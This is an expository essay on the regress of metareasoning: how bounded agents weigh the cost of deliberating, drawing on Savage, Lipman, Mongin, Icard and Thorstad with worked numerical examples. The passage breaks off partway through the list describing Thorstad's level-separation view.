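# The regress of metareasoning: how bounded agents account for the cost of deliberating

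## Why counting the cost of thinking starts a regress

Metareasoning is reasoning about what to think about, by which method and for how long. It is useful to people and computer programs because thinking takes time and effort that they could use for something else. For a bounded agent, which has limited time, memory or computing power, more thought is sometimes not worth the resources it takes. But working out whether more thought is worthwhile is also thinking, and it uses resources too. The agent must then consider whether that thinking is worthwhile, and the series has no obvious end.

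In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), the statistician Leonard Savage gave the problem its best-known form by imagining a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Under expected utility theory, an agent gives each possible outcome a probability and a value, then picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average value. Those probabilities have to agree with logic. Every digit of π follows from its definition, so an agent who knows the definition must give the true digit a probability of 1 and put all the money on it. The only sure way to do this is to compute the digit, even if the prize is $5 and the computing costs $500. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that the attempt would end in paradox. Savage had already guessed in a 1954 book that treating calculation as an act to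 choose would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, finds two problems in these remarks. The first, which philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience, is how to describe the beliefs of somebody who knows what π is but does not know the digit. The second, which leads to the regress, is how to judge ways of deliberating when deliberation costs something.

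Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) gives an example from economics. An agent can take either $100 or f(1) dollars, where f is a complicated function written out in full. Suppose f(1) is 0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 if it is not. The agent can read the definition, so it has all the information it needs to choose correctly, but it still does not know which option pays more.

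### The ladder of decision problems

Instead of picking one of the two sums right away, Lipman's agent can try to compute f(1) or approximate it with something simpler. Each of these is a decision procedure, meaning a method for reaching a choice, including any computations the agent runs first. Lipman points out that it looks inconsistent to assume the agent picks the best procedure, because the model began from the premise that finding the best action is too hard, and finding the best procedure may be just as hard. The agent may not know whether its calculator can handle the function. It could first buy a book of algorithms or learn a new programming language, but these are ways of choosing a procedure, and the agent may be unsure about them too.

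Thorstad, in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, sets out the same series as a ladder, using the decision of how much to save for retirement this year:

- In D0 the agent chooses an action, here an amount of money to save.
- In D1 it can also choose a decision procedure for arriving at an amount.
- In D2 it can also choose a way of selecting that procedure.

D3 adds ways of choosing among the ways of selecting, and so on. The reason for each step is that the previous problem left out a costly choice the agent could make. Anyone who accepts this reason for the step from D0 to D1 has no obvious grounds for refusing the step from D1 to D2. The regress is this series, in which each decision about how to decide calls for a further decision about how to make it.

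Computer scientists usually distinguish two levels of reasoning. The object level is reasoning about what to do in the world, such as estimating a pension fund's return. The meta level is reasoning about which object-level reasoning to do and when to stop, such as deciding whether to compare three funds or thirty.

### What the levels cost

For example, an agent might choose between a safe option worth 10 and a risky one worth 18 if some remote digit of π is even and 0 if it is odd. An agent that has not computed the digit has no reason to favour either case, so the risky option is worth 9 on average and the safe one is better. At a cost of 1, the agent can first run a check that reveals the digit. It then gets 18 if the digit is even and takes the safe 10 if it is odd, for an average of 14. The check therefore raises the expected payoff by 4, for a net gain of 3.

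But the agent has to do the calculation in the last paragraph to know that the check is worth running. Suppose that calculation also costs 1, deciding to do it costs another 1, and every further level costs the same. Each level adds to the total cost without changing what the agent finally does. The table compares this case with one in which each level costs half as much as the level below it.

| Levels, counting the check | Total cost at 1 each | Payoff after costs | Total cost if each level costs half the one below | Payoff after costs |
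|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 1.75 | 12.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 1.875 | 12.125 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 1.9375 | 12.0625 |
| Infinitely many | No limit | No limit to the loss | 2 | 12 |

If every level costs 1, four levels use up the whole gain of 4, and a fifth leaves the agent worse off than if it had taken the safe option without thinking. If each level costs half as much as the one below, infinitely many levels cost only 2 in total, and the agent still comes out 2 ahead. More generally, if each level costs a fraction r of the one below, the total is 1/(1 − r), which stays under 4 as long as r is less than 3/4. But the costs must shrink fast enough. If the levels cost 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total passes 4 at the thirty-first level and grows without limit.

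No real machine can complete the halving schedule. If the check takes one second and each level takes half the time of the one below, the infinite series adds up to two seconds. But a processor that needs at least a billionth of a second for any step cannot keep to this schedule at the thirty-first level, which would have to finish in about 0.93 billionths of a second. From there on, each level takes at least a billionth of a second, so infinitely many of them would take forever. Whatever the schedule, a machine with a fixed amount of time and a minimum time per step can complete only finitely many levels.

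The levels above the check can be worth their cost when they can change what happens below. Suppose the check costs either 1 or 9, with equal chance, and finding out which costs 0.5. After costs, an agent that always runs the check averages 9, and one that never runs it gets 10. An agent that first finds out the cost, and then runs the check only if it is 1, averages 11.

Icard found the same pattern in a simulation. The agents faced randomly generated decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 100, and could draw random samples from a model of the situation before choosing. Each sample cost about 1.5 on average. Seven of the agents always drew a fixed number of samples. An eighth used a crude rule with five cases to set the number according to the cost of a sample, and Icard deducted the cost of one extra sample for applying the rule. Over 100,000 runs, the eighth agent averaged 68.5,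 against 67.4 for the best of the fixed agents. Without the deduction it averaged 70.6, so the meta level still improved the result, but its own cost removed about two thirds of the advantage.

### Hacking's reply

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same 1967 journal issue and did not find the regress paradoxical. In his view, an agent can count the cost of as many levels of deliberation as it likes, provided it ignores the cost of the topmost decision. His example is a programmer who chooses between an exact calculation and a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by drawing random samples. The choice takes ten minutes with a pencil, while the calculation takes hours of computer time. Practical people round their cost estimates to one or two per cent anyway, so they can ignore the ten minutes.

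This is sensible advice for a long job. Ten minutes is two per cent of a little over eight hours, but it is a sixth of an hour-long job, and in the running example a single extra level uses up a quarter of the check's benefit. Icard objects more generally that Hacking's case works because it has one meta level that takes little time, and that it doesn't show the upper levels take little time elsewhere. Icard would rather calculate than assume. In a version of the story, a scientist has to advise the authorities on whether the roads will be icy, and can first spend an hour finding out whether an exact calculation is feasible. Even when the model counts that hour, spending it is better than guessing or starting either method straight away. Hacking was right about the programmer, but how far the case generalises remains an open question.

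### Cost, existence and justification

The regress raises three separate questions: whether the total cost stays finite, whether a best choice exists, and what justifies an agent in stopping. Answering one of them for a given case may leave the others open.

At a flat cost of 1 per level, the whole ladder has an infinite cost. There is still a best choice, which is to run the check once and act, for a payoff of 13. This choice avoids the infinite cost because it doesn't involve climbing further.

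Higher levels can also improve the decision. Suppose a procedure with n levels leaves the agent with 13 − 1/n after all costs. One level yields 12, two yield 12.5, and a hundred yield 12.99. Each procedure has a finite cost, but adding a level always gives a better one, so the agent cannot follow an instruction to choose the best. Thorstad describes the corresponding threat to the theory of bounded rationality: if the series of levels as a whole has no solution, there may be nothing that it is rational for a bounded agent to do. Economists have worked mostly on this question, and Lipman proves for one formal model that a long enough series of enlarged problems reaches a fixed point.

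Justification is a separate matter, because an agent may not know which choice is best even when one exists. Icard compares such an agent to a person at the entrance of a maze. The person is physically able to walk straight to the exit, and that would be best, but advice to do so is useless to somebody who does not know the way. Similarly, running the check once and then acting is the best course in the running example, but an agent that has not done the sum has no particular reason to believe this, and doing the sum costs 1. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, observes that people do stop moving to higher-order problems at some finite point, and asks why it is rational to stop. A machine's limits guarantee only that it will stop somewhere, not that it will stop at a sensible point.

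### When the regress is vicious

Philosophers call a regress vicious when it gives a reason to reject the theory that produces it, and benign when it does not. Being endless is not enough to make a regress vicious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares two series with the same structure. Every natural number has a successor, so there are infinitely many numbers, and few people object to that. If every event has an earlier event as its cause, there are infinitely many events, which looks wrong because the past seems to be finite. Yet infinitely many events could fit into two minutes if the gap between them kept halving, though not if every change takes some minimum time.

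If the ladder of decision problems is only a list that a theorist could write down, then D17 exists just as the number 17 does, and nobody has to solve it. Lipman and Thorstad both read the ladder this way. In Lipman's model, the modeller uses the infinite sequence to find an accurate description of the agent's options, and the agent never thinks through it.

The regress resembles the events if the agent has to complete every level before it acts. The order of work then causes more trouble than the cost. The agent must choose a procedure before it runs one, and must choose how to choose before that, so if the levels never end, there is no first task. Even a machine with no minimum step time could not begin. Icard traces Savage's suspicion of paradox to this demand: if rational deliberation always required a separate rational decision about how to proceed, no deliberation could start. The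 philosopher Gilbert Ryle had made much the same point in 1949, concluding that thinking can be appropriate without any earlier act of considering whether it is appropriate.

Giving up the demand lets the agent start, but it leaves the question of justification, where a regress can be vicious even if deliberating takes no time or effort at any level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a bag of sugar that Anne borrows from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. We can say where each person got the sugar, but not why there is any sugar in the chain. Now suppose that an action is rational only because a rational procedure produced it, and that the procedure is rational only because a rational choice one level up selected it. Each choice then gets its rationality from the level above, but no level is the source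 of it. Some philosophers accept this for other regresses. Ricki Bliss argues that a chain of things that depend on one another for their existence does explain each member, and that it was never meant to explain the whole. Applied to deliberation, such a chain would explain why the agent ran a particular check, but not why any of the agent's thinking counts as rational, and adding another level would not help.

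## Formal models of the regress in economics

Most economic models leave out the cost of thinking. The few that include it often treat it like any other cost, so the agent refines its calculation until a little more refinement would cost as much as the agent expects to gain from it. In 1964 William Baumol and Richard Quandt called the result an "optimally imperfect decision".

Suppose a firm sets its price by a rule of thumb that earns 36 less than the perfect price would. After T hours of analysis the expected loss falls to 36/(1 + T), and each hour costs 1. The firm does best to analyse for five hours, at a cost of 5, which leaves an expected loss of 6. But to choose five hours the firm has to know the formula, which depends on how much less the rule of thumb earns than the perfect price would, and that is what the firm couldn't work out. So although the model appears to describe limited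 rationality, because the firm never finds the perfect price, it leaves out the cost of solving this new problem.

In 1975, the economist Sidney Winter wrote that an optimization that accounts for its own costs "sounds like it may involve the logical difficulties of self-reference" (quoted in Conlisk's *Why Bounded Rationality?*, 1996). Lipman, who cites Winter, states the objection as one of inconsistency, since such a model limits the agent's rationality at the object level but not at the meta level.

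Conlisk writes the regress as P, F(P), F(F(P)) and so on, where P is the original problem and F adds the cost of solving the preceding problem. A modeller who stops at any point in this series leaves out the cost of solving the last problem. Two formal models continue the series without stopping, and their results are nearly opposite.

### A firm that pays its programmers

*Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (Mongin, 2000) describes a firm that has to choose its output at a given wage, with labour as its only input. The model simplifies one that Mongin published with Bernard Walliser in 1988. A rule assigns an output to every possible wage, and the best rule, r1, gives the most profitable output at each wage.

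So far the firm has ignored the cost of working out its output. It employs programmers for this, and they earn the same wage e as everybody else. At level 2 the firm therefore subtracts their pay. For each wage e, it looks for the rule r with the highest value of

U(e, r(e)) − C1(e, r)

where U is the firm's profit and C1 is the cost of running the rule. The firm now has a rule for choosing rules, r2, which also takes programming. Level 3 subtracts the cost of that, and so on. In Mongin's words, "No programme automatically takes account of its own cost". The cost of the work at one level shows up only at the next.

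The effect of adding levels depends on the costs. Mongin assumes that a rule costs more to run if it can prescribe a larger number of different decisions. Suppose the wage is either 2 or 4 an hour. A large output earns 100 at the low wage and nothing at the high wage, while a small output earns 70 at the low wage and 40 at the high wage. A rule that can prescribe either output takes five hours of programming, and a rule that always prescribes the same output takes one.

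| Rule | Profit at wage 2 | After programming | Profit at wage 4 | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large at 2, small at 4 | 100 | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Always large | 100 | 98 | 0 | −4 |
| Always small | 70 | 68 | 40 | 36 |
| Small at 2, large at 4 | 70 | 60 | 0 | −20 |

If programming costs are ignored, no rule beats the one in the top row at either wage. When they are included, "always large" is best at the low wage and "always small" is best at the high one, so the firm drops its original rule. But "use always-large at wage 2 and always-small at wage 4" is itself a rule that varies with the wage. Once the cost of running it is included at level 3, the firm can again save money at each wage by switching to a rule that does not vary with the wage. This repeats at every later level. The number of candidate rules also grows, from 4 at level 1 to 16 at level 2 and 256 at level 3.

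Mongin counts a regress as harmless if it converges, which here means that the recommended decision stays the same from some level on. Under the cost assumption, this requires r1 to prescribe the same output at every wage, which is a severe condition. As Thorstad notes in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, a way of deliberating that always gives the same answer is usually irrational, because it ignores the evidence.

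The instability is less dramatic than it looks, though, because only the firm's decision rule changes from level to level in the example. At every level, the firm still produces a large amount at the low wage and a small amount at the high one. Mongin mentions that one could test for convergence in the final decisions instead of the rules, which would make the example converge at once, but finds this test less plausible.

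The example also depends on when the firm learns the wage. "Always large" saves money at wage 2 only if the firm already knows the wage when it picks the rule. Suppose the firm has to pick one rule before learning the wage and thinks the two wages equally likely. The rule that adapts to the wage then averages 55 after programming costs, against 52 for "always small" and 47 for "always large", so the firm keeps it. Because this choice doesn't vary with the wage, the next level has nothing to simplify. Mongin makes a related point, warning that the regress would change completely if the wage did not affect the costs of all levels at once.

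### Whether optimizing is always rational

Mongin uses the example of the firm to argue against a view attributed to Herbert Simon, the economist who developed the idea of bounded rationality. On this view, people can be rational without optimizing, but optimizing is still one way of being rational. Mongin calls a principle reflectively coherent in a given case if it leads to the same conclusion whether the agent applies it only to its circumstances or also to its own use of the principle. Optimizing fails this test in the firm's case, because it leads to r1 when the firm applies it only to its circumstances, but to a different conclusion when the firm also applies it to its own optimizing. A comparable failure in ethics would be to promote tolerance by killing the intolerant.

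Mongin allows that economists who only want to predict behaviour may not care about the regress. Anyone who defends optimizing as rational has to care, but could reply that people reason through only a few levels and cannot even define the costs of the higher ones. Mongin answers first that infinitely many stages might fit into a finite time if each were short enough, but this does not help a machine with a minimum time per step. His better answer is that an agent optimizing only up to level 5 is not fully optimizing. An economist who still wants to describe it as an optimizer has to assume that it also does the best thing at level 6 and above, perhaps without knowing it. That assumption requires well-defined costs at those levels, so the regress returns as a problem for the theory.

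Mongin agrees that every decision principle has a regress, but he still faults optimizing because he denies that all of these regresses diverge. A firm, for example, could optimize up to some level and then keep the result at every higher level. This routine is stable by construction, although Mongin concedes that it may be grossly inefficient. In the earlier bet on a digit of π, an agent that always took the safe option without thinking would also be stable, but it would get 10, while an agent that ran the check would average 13. Stability is therefore at most one requirement among several, and it does not determine the level at which an agent should stop.

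Mongin presents this as an argument rather than an impossibility theorem. He concludes that optimizing is sometimes irrational, and so does not imply rationality. The example supports this conclusion for an agent that has to justify its rule again at every level, with full knowledge of the wage each time. It gives weaker support for an agent that evaluates a whole way of deciding once, in advance.

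### States, computations and procedures

Lipman examines whether the agent's list of options ever stops growing, rather than whether the best rule at one level is still the best at the next.

In the earlier choice between $100 and f(1) dollars, the agent doesn't know whether a certain 500-digit number is prime, so it doesn't know whether f(1) is 0 or 200. Lipman first represents this uncertainty with two states of the world, one where the number is prime and one where it isn't. One of these states is logically impossible, since arithmetic determines whether the number is prime, but the model includes both because the agent can't tell which is impossible. The idea comes from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who called such states "impossible possible worlds".

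A computation is a function that gives an output for each state. A test of whether the number is prime gives different outputs in the two states, so an agent that runs it learns which state is impossible. The agent learns nothing from a computation that gives the same output in both.

A decision procedure begins with either an action or a computation. If it begins with an action, it is complete. If it begins with a computation, it specifies which action to take or which computation to run next for each possible output. The result is a tree, and Lipman calls each sequence of computations and outputs along a branch a history. Every history is finite but can be arbitrarily long, so the set of procedures includes some that compute forever without acting.

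Suppose the agent thinks the two states equally likely. Then f(1) is worth $100 on average, the same as the sure $100. Running the test and taking the better option is worth $150 before costs. But the agent may not know what the test costs. If it costs either $10 or $80, with equal chances, testing is worth $105 after costs. This uncertainty requires a second set of states, which makes new procedures possible. The agent could pay $5 to find out what the test costs, then run it if it costs $10 and take the sure $100 if it costs $80. This procedure is worth $115 after costs. The agent may then be unsure whether finding out will cost $5, which requires a third set of states.

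The general construction starts with D0, the set of actions, and S0, the set of states that describes the agent's uncertainty about them. D1 contains every procedure that the agent can build from computations on S0, including the plain actions. S1 describes the extra uncertainty about the procedures in D1, such as what they cost. D2 contains every procedure built from computations on S0 and S1 together, and so on. Lipman requires only that adding options doesn't change how the agent sees the options it already had.

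At a fixed point, the set of states describes all the agent's uncertainty about the options, and the set of options includes every procedure for reducing that uncertainty, so another round of the construction adds nothing to either set.

### Why the options can keep growing

If every function from states to outputs counts as a computation, there is no fixed point. For any subset of the states, some computation gives one output in exactly those states and a different output elsewhere, so there are at least as many computations as subsets. Georg Cantor proved that every set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. Ten states, for example, have 1,024 subsets, including the empty one. Each computation also gives the agent at least one procedure that uses it, so the options would always outnumber the states that are supposed to describe the agent's uncertainty about them.

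Lipman avoids this by limiting how much one computation can reveal. The agent's uncertainty has separate components, S0, S1, S2 and so on, and each computation may depend on only a limited number of them. The limit can be a very large infinite number, so it excludes little that a real agent would do.

Even with this limit, going through all the finite levels may not be enough. Let Dω be the set of all procedures that appear at some finite level. A procedure could first run a computation about S0, then one that needs information from S1, then one that needs information from S2, and so on. Each step is available at some finite level, but no finite level contains the whole procedure, so it is not in Dω. Yet it is a legitimate way of reducing the uncertainty that has built up over those levels. Similarly, collecting all the subsets of {1}, then of {1, 2}, then of {1, 2, 3} and so on never yields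 the set of all even numbers.

This procedure computes forever, but Lipman shows that limiting the number of steps would not exclude the problem. If a computation can have infinitely many different outputs, a procedure can have the agent run it once and then ask a question about S1 after one output, S2 after another, S3 after a third, and so on. Such a procedure takes only two steps on any branch but still draws on every finite level.

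### Going past the finite levels

The solution is to continue the sequence, using ordinals to count past the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω. A sequence that continues in this way is called transfinite. At level ω + 1 the agent gets every procedure that draws on all the finite levels, including the one that Dω left out. These procedures bring new uncertainty, which leads to further levels. Stopping at ω + ω fails for the same reason as stopping at ω, because a procedure can draw on levels ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on, and no level below ω + ω contains it.

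In both cases, a countable list of smaller levels, meaning one no longer than the list of whole numbers, climbs all the way to the stopping point. The length of the shortest list that does this is called the ordinal's cofinality. The first uncountable ordinal, ω1, is the smallest ordinal that no countable list of smaller levels reaches. If a procedure draws on only countably many levels below ω1, some level below ω1 is higher than all of them, so the procedure is already among the options at a level below ω1.

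Lipman proves that the construction reaches a fixed point at such a level if the level's cofinality is greater than both the number of histories that any procedure can generate and the limit on the number of components that a computation can use. The number of different outputs limits the number of histories. If outputs are finite strings of symbols, as on a computer, every procedure has at most countably many histories. If each computation also uses at most countably many components, the construction reaches a fixed point by ω1. Other assumptions may require a longer sequence, but a long enough one always exists.

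The finite levels are sufficient if every computation has finitely many possible outputs, every procedure has a limit on its steps, and a computation can use only a fixed finite number of components. Suppose each computation outputs yes or no, no branch has more than ten computations, and each computation uses at most three components. A procedure then contains at most 1,023 computations across all its branches, so it uses at most 3,069 components, and some finite level contains it. Each option therefore uses only finitely many levels, although the full set of options still draws on infinitely many.

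Lipman also considers the assumption that new procedures stop adding new uncertainty after some level, which would end the growth directly. This would be too convenient, because the uncertainty represents the limits of the agent's rationality. The three finiteness conditions are much easier to accept for a machine with a deadline and a minimum time per step. Lipman agrees that a limit on steps is appropriate for such a machine, but finds it artificial when the agent has no obvious deadline and always has time for one more computation.

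### A comparison with beliefs about beliefs

Game theorists had already modeled a similar regress. In a game, one player's best move depends on what the other believes, which depends on what the other thinks the first player believes, and so on. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 how to build a model containing this entire hierarchy of beliefs. They start with a set of possible states, add probability distributions over those states, then add distributions over the other player's distributions, and continue through all the finite levels without having to go beyond them, as Lipman does.

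The probabilities that a belief assigns at every finite level determine the probabilities it assigns to the whole infinite sequence. In Lipman's model, one can likewise approximate the endless procedure by cutting it off after n steps and taking some fixed action, but the agent's opinion of the endless procedure need not be the limit of its opinions of the shortened ones. The agent might value the shortened versions at 12, 12.5, 12.67 and so on, and the endless one at zero because it never leads to an action. Assuming that opinions are continuous would rule this out, but Lipman sees no good reason to impose that assumption on an agent's rough first impressions.

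### How much the fixed point settles

At the fixed point, the agent's options include all the ways it has of improving its view of its options. Lipman argues that the modeller can then assume that the agent picks the option it perceives as best, because nothing else would explain its choice. Winter's charge was that an agent with limited rationality could not know which procedure is really best. Lipman answers it by changing "optimal" to mean best in the agent's own view, so the agent can be badly wrong about what a computation costs or reveals and still choose optimally.

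In Lipman's model, no procedure can resolve all the uncertainty about itself, much as no programme in Mongin's firm accounts for its own cost. Lipman's fixed point gives the agent a complete list of options, but the agent never becomes certain about all of them.

A complete list also need not contain a best option. Lipman's theorem assumes almost nothing about how the agent values its options, so it is very general but does not guarantee that any option has the highest value. In the earlier example where each extra level raises the payoff a little, the list can be complete and still have no best member if the endless procedure is worth nothing. A modeller who wants to assume that the agent picks the best option has to add conditions that guarantee there is one.

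Critics mostly object that the construction is remote from real decisions. Conlisk sees no reason to think that series such as P, F(P), F(F(P)) often converge, or that the limit would describe any actual decision maker. Thorstad adds that thinking about each level takes much more effort than thinking about the one below, and soon brings little benefit. Levels further into the transfinite seem less relevant to the problems a bounded agent faces. Thorstad thinks a good solution should identify the decision problem the agent faces, show that it typically has a rational answer, and explain how a bounded agent could be facing it. Thorstad's own solution is to evaluate each level separately, which requires no limit.

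Lipman replies that the modeller works through the levels and the agent does not, since the ordinals are needed only in the proof. This is a fair reply to the complaint that no agent could think through infinitely many levels, but a weaker one to the complaint about which problem the agent faces, because the final list of options includes procedures that no real agent can carry out, such as those that never stop. The finiteness conditions remove most of these. For a machine that satisfies these conditions, every procedure on the list has a limited number of steps and uses finitely many components. The machine may still lack the time or memory for most of the list, but the model no longer includes uncountable levels.

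Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, discusses a different difficulty with the impossible states. Suppose an agent can bet on each of the first 10,000 digits of √2 and thinks that any of them could be any digit. The model then needs at least 100,000 states, only one of which is possible, and a standard theory would require the agent to have preferences over every way of assigning payoffs to them. That is a strange demand to make of an agent with limited rationality. Lipman therefore starts from the agent's choices and derives the states from them. If the agent takes $100 over a box that in fact holds $200, and the contents depend on a digit of √2, the modeller infers that the agent thinks the box might be empty and adds an impossible state in which it is.

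On this approach the regress objection is moot, as Lipman puts it, because the optimization only describes whatever the agent manages to do. That works for an economist who observes people making choices, but an engineer has to produce the behaviour and has no choices to observe until the agent exists.

### Building an agent

Lipman states that the 1991 result is nonconstructive. It proves that suitable options, states and values exist but does not show how to find them. It also takes the agent's perceptions as given rather than deriving them from the facts of the problem. In the prime-number example, somebody would have to supply the even odds that the number is prime, the two possible costs of the test and the cost of finding out which is right. If these numbers are wrong, the agent may choose what it perceives as best and still do worse than an agent that took the $100 immediately.

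Picking the perceived best option also takes no effort in the model. A real program has to search its options, compare them and stop, and each step uses the same processor as the task itself. Conlisk advises modeling P and F(P) and ignoring the rest, so the agent weighs the cost of deliberating about its decision, but the model leaves out the cost of that weighing. Learning could justify this omission, since an agent that faces many similar problems might gradually find the right amount of effort. Conlisk points out that this requires the best amount to stay the same across problems and the agent to find it, so the assumption may be no more than a convenient compromise. Researchers who study bounded optimality instead leave the search for a good program to the designer, who can do it before the machine has to act.

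The way a problem is written down can affect what an agent chooses. Lipman gives the example of an agent with 45,000 strategies in a game, listed in rows. If the strategy in the first row is worse than the one in the second whatever the other players do, the agent will probably notice and avoid it. If the better strategy is in row 20,000 instead, the agent is more likely to use the bad one, even though the game is the same.

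## Philosophical arguments about when to stop deliberating

Lipman's theorem gives the agent a complete list of options, and Mongin's model tests whether a decision rule still selects itself when it is used to choose among decision rules. Neither explains why an agent that simply stops deliberating and acts is rational. Philosophers have given several explanations, but some of them show only that a rational agent must be able to stop somewhere, not where it should stop.

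### Ryle's argument against prior planning

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the view that an action is intelligent because the agent planned it first. The argument, which Mongin quotes at length, goes roughly as follows:

1. An action is intelligent only if it gets its intelligence from an earlier act of planning.
2. Planning is also something people do, and they can do it shrewdly or stupidly.
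3. So intelligent planning needs an earlier act of planning to plan, which needs another before it, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can finish an endless series of acts before doing anything.
5. People do act intelligently, so the first premise is false.

Ryle did not state the fourth premise, and seems to have thought the infinite regress absurd enough without it. Mongin objects that a regress is not absurd just because it is infinite. Game theorists often assume that all the players know the rules, know that the others know them, know that the others know that they know them, and so on forever, and nobody thinks this assumption absurd.

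The fourth premise answers this objection. The players' knowledge can all exist at once, but Ryle's acts of planning have to happen one after another, in a series with no first member. The argument works against anyone who requires a separate act of planning before every intelligent act, but not against the weaker view that intelligent people use what they know without first stopping to think about it. Cath (2013), in *Regarding a Regress*, defends intellectualism, the position Ryle attacked, against several such arguments and concludes that none succeeds. But a defender who drops the requirement of a prior act of thinking has already granted that some intelligent acts don't need one, which is what matters for the regress of deliberation.

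Ryle's conclusion is also weak. In the earlier bet on a digit of π, one agent takes the risky option without thinking and averages 9, while another runs the check out of habit and averages 13. Neither plans first, so Ryle's argument allows both to be intelligent, but it gives no reason to prefer the second.

### Good procedures and good-enough choices

Herbert Simon proposed judging the deliberation instead of the choice. In a 1976 paper, he wrote that behaviour is procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Substantive rationality, by contrast, depends on whether the choice itself suits the agent's goals and circumstances. Mongin points out that on the procedural view, two well-conducted deliberations in the same circumstances could reach different conclusions.

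This suggests a simple answer to the regress. An action is rational if appropriate deliberation produced it, and appropriate deliberation can be short when time is limited, so an agent can rationally stop even if more thought would have found a better action. But the regress returns if deliberation is appropriate only when an appropriate choice one level up selected it. Defining appropriate deliberation as deliberation that produces good results for the time and effort it takes avoids the regress, but the agent may have no idea which deliberation that is.

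Simon's best-known example of an economical procedure is satisficing. A satisficer sets a minimum standard, called an aspiration level, then looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets the standard. In an example from *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, somebody going to a conference takes the first hotel room they find that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and comes with a continental breakfast.

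The philosopher Jon Elster used satisficing to stop the regress in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The reasoning seems to be:

1. An agent that wants the best choice always has a reason to ask whether it is deliberating in the best way.
2. An agent that wants a good-enough choice can do without this question.
3. So at some level it can rationally decide to deliberate no further, and act.

Thorstad replies that a satisficer must also choose an aspiration level, an order in which to look at the options and a way of adjusting the level as it learns more. People often deliberate about all three. The π bet shows how much can depend on the aspiration level. A satisficer that wants at least 10 takes the safe option and stops. One that wants 12 rejects both immediate options and runs the check, which leaves 13 after its cost. One that wants 15 finds nothing acceptable and keeps looking. So a satisficer stops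 at a sensible point only if its aspiration level is sensible, and finding such a level is another higher-order problem.

A defender of Elster could answer that people don't choose their aspiration levels, because they start with one from habit and adjust it as they go. That is often true, but then the habit stops the regress, and satisficing isn't essential. An agent who habitually picks the best of the first three options would also avoid the regress.

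*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls the question of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem" and accepts a less than optimal decision at the highest level. Its deeper reason is that "optimal" may not mean much when one can always extend the analysis. This is right when every extra level improves the payoff a little, because there is then no best stopping point. But the π bet has a best stopping point, and an agent that misses it loses 3.

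### Rational procedures and irrational actions

The economist Frank Knight noticed a related puzzle in 1921 while discussing a boy who picks berries. The boy doesn't draw utility curves, and at most compares the next few berries with the effort of picking them. Knight approved, and wrote in a footnote that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth. Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, suspects that by "irrational" Knight meant only that the boy doesn't calculate like an agent in an economics textbook. On this reading, the remark is sensible and not paradoxical.

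Thorstad thinks there is still something to explain, because sensible procedures can lead to actions that look plainly irrational. The satisficer looking for a hotel might reject an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, then book a barely adequate one for nearly $150. If somebody pointed this out, the satisficer would probably want to change the booking. Thorstad calls this the problem of rational irrationality and pairs it with the regress, because philosophers have tried the same two solutions on both.

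Simon's solution, which Thorstad calls the way of indirection, is to count an act as rational if a rational way of choosing led to it. For example, satisficing was a rational way to choose a room, so booking the room was rational. Applied to the regress, this means finding the rational option for the whole series of levels, for example at Lipman's fixed point, and counting whatever follows from that option as rational too.

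Thorstad's main objection uses a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. People seem to make the mistake by reading "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00".

These people do seem to monitor their own thinking. They take longer over the puzzle than over similar ones without a trap, and they feel less sure of their answers. So they notice a risk of error but still don't redo the sum.

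This can be a good policy. Suppose people lose 1 point by calculating carefully and 10 points by answering wrongly. Redoing a sum is then worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 10 per cent. If people who feel this kind of doubt are wrong 8 per cent of the time, they should trust the quick answer. Over a hundred such puzzles, they would lose 80 points through eight mistakes, including the one on the bat-and-ball puzzle, but would lose 100 points by redoing every sum.

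In Thorstad's view, people who answer 10 cents have used good metacognition, psychologists' term for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, but they have reasoned badly about the price, and their belief about it is irrational. If they bet on their answer, the bet is irrational too. The way of indirection implies that the reasoning, the belief and the bet are all rational, since good metacognition led to them.

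A defender of indirection might say that the agents were unlucky rather than irrational, since they estimated that the quick method was the better gamble. Thorstad has to assume that the wording of the puzzle counts against them, because it implies that the quick method fails here, whatever its usual error rate. That seems fair when the sum is so easy, but the definition of π also determines its remote digits, and few people would call somebody irrational for not knowing them. Thorstad's verdict therefore depends on how much an agent ought to infer from the information it already has, which is Savage's problem of logical omniscience again.

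Thorstad calls the other solution the way of weakening. The philosopher Michael Slote suggested in 1984 that an action is right if it is good enough, which would make the hotel booking right. Slote imagined somebody who sells a house for a satisfactory price when a higher one is available with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad sees no reason to refuse the extra money, which the seller could at least give to charity. He suspects that the refusal seems acceptable only because people struggle to imagine a higher price with no drawbacks. People also tend to take back their mistakes when they notice them, which would be odd if rationality required only a good-enough answer.

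Thorstad objects to using "good enough" as the test of whether the choice of a hotel was right, but does not object to satisficing as a way of choosing one.

### Judging each level separately

Thorstad's own solution, the way of level separation, keeps the maximizing test and applies it directly at every level:

1. Whether something is rational depends on how it compares with its own alternatives, and not on what led to it.
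2. The rational option is the one with the highest expected utility.
3. The cost of thinking affects the expected utility of a way of deliberating, but not that of a hotel room.
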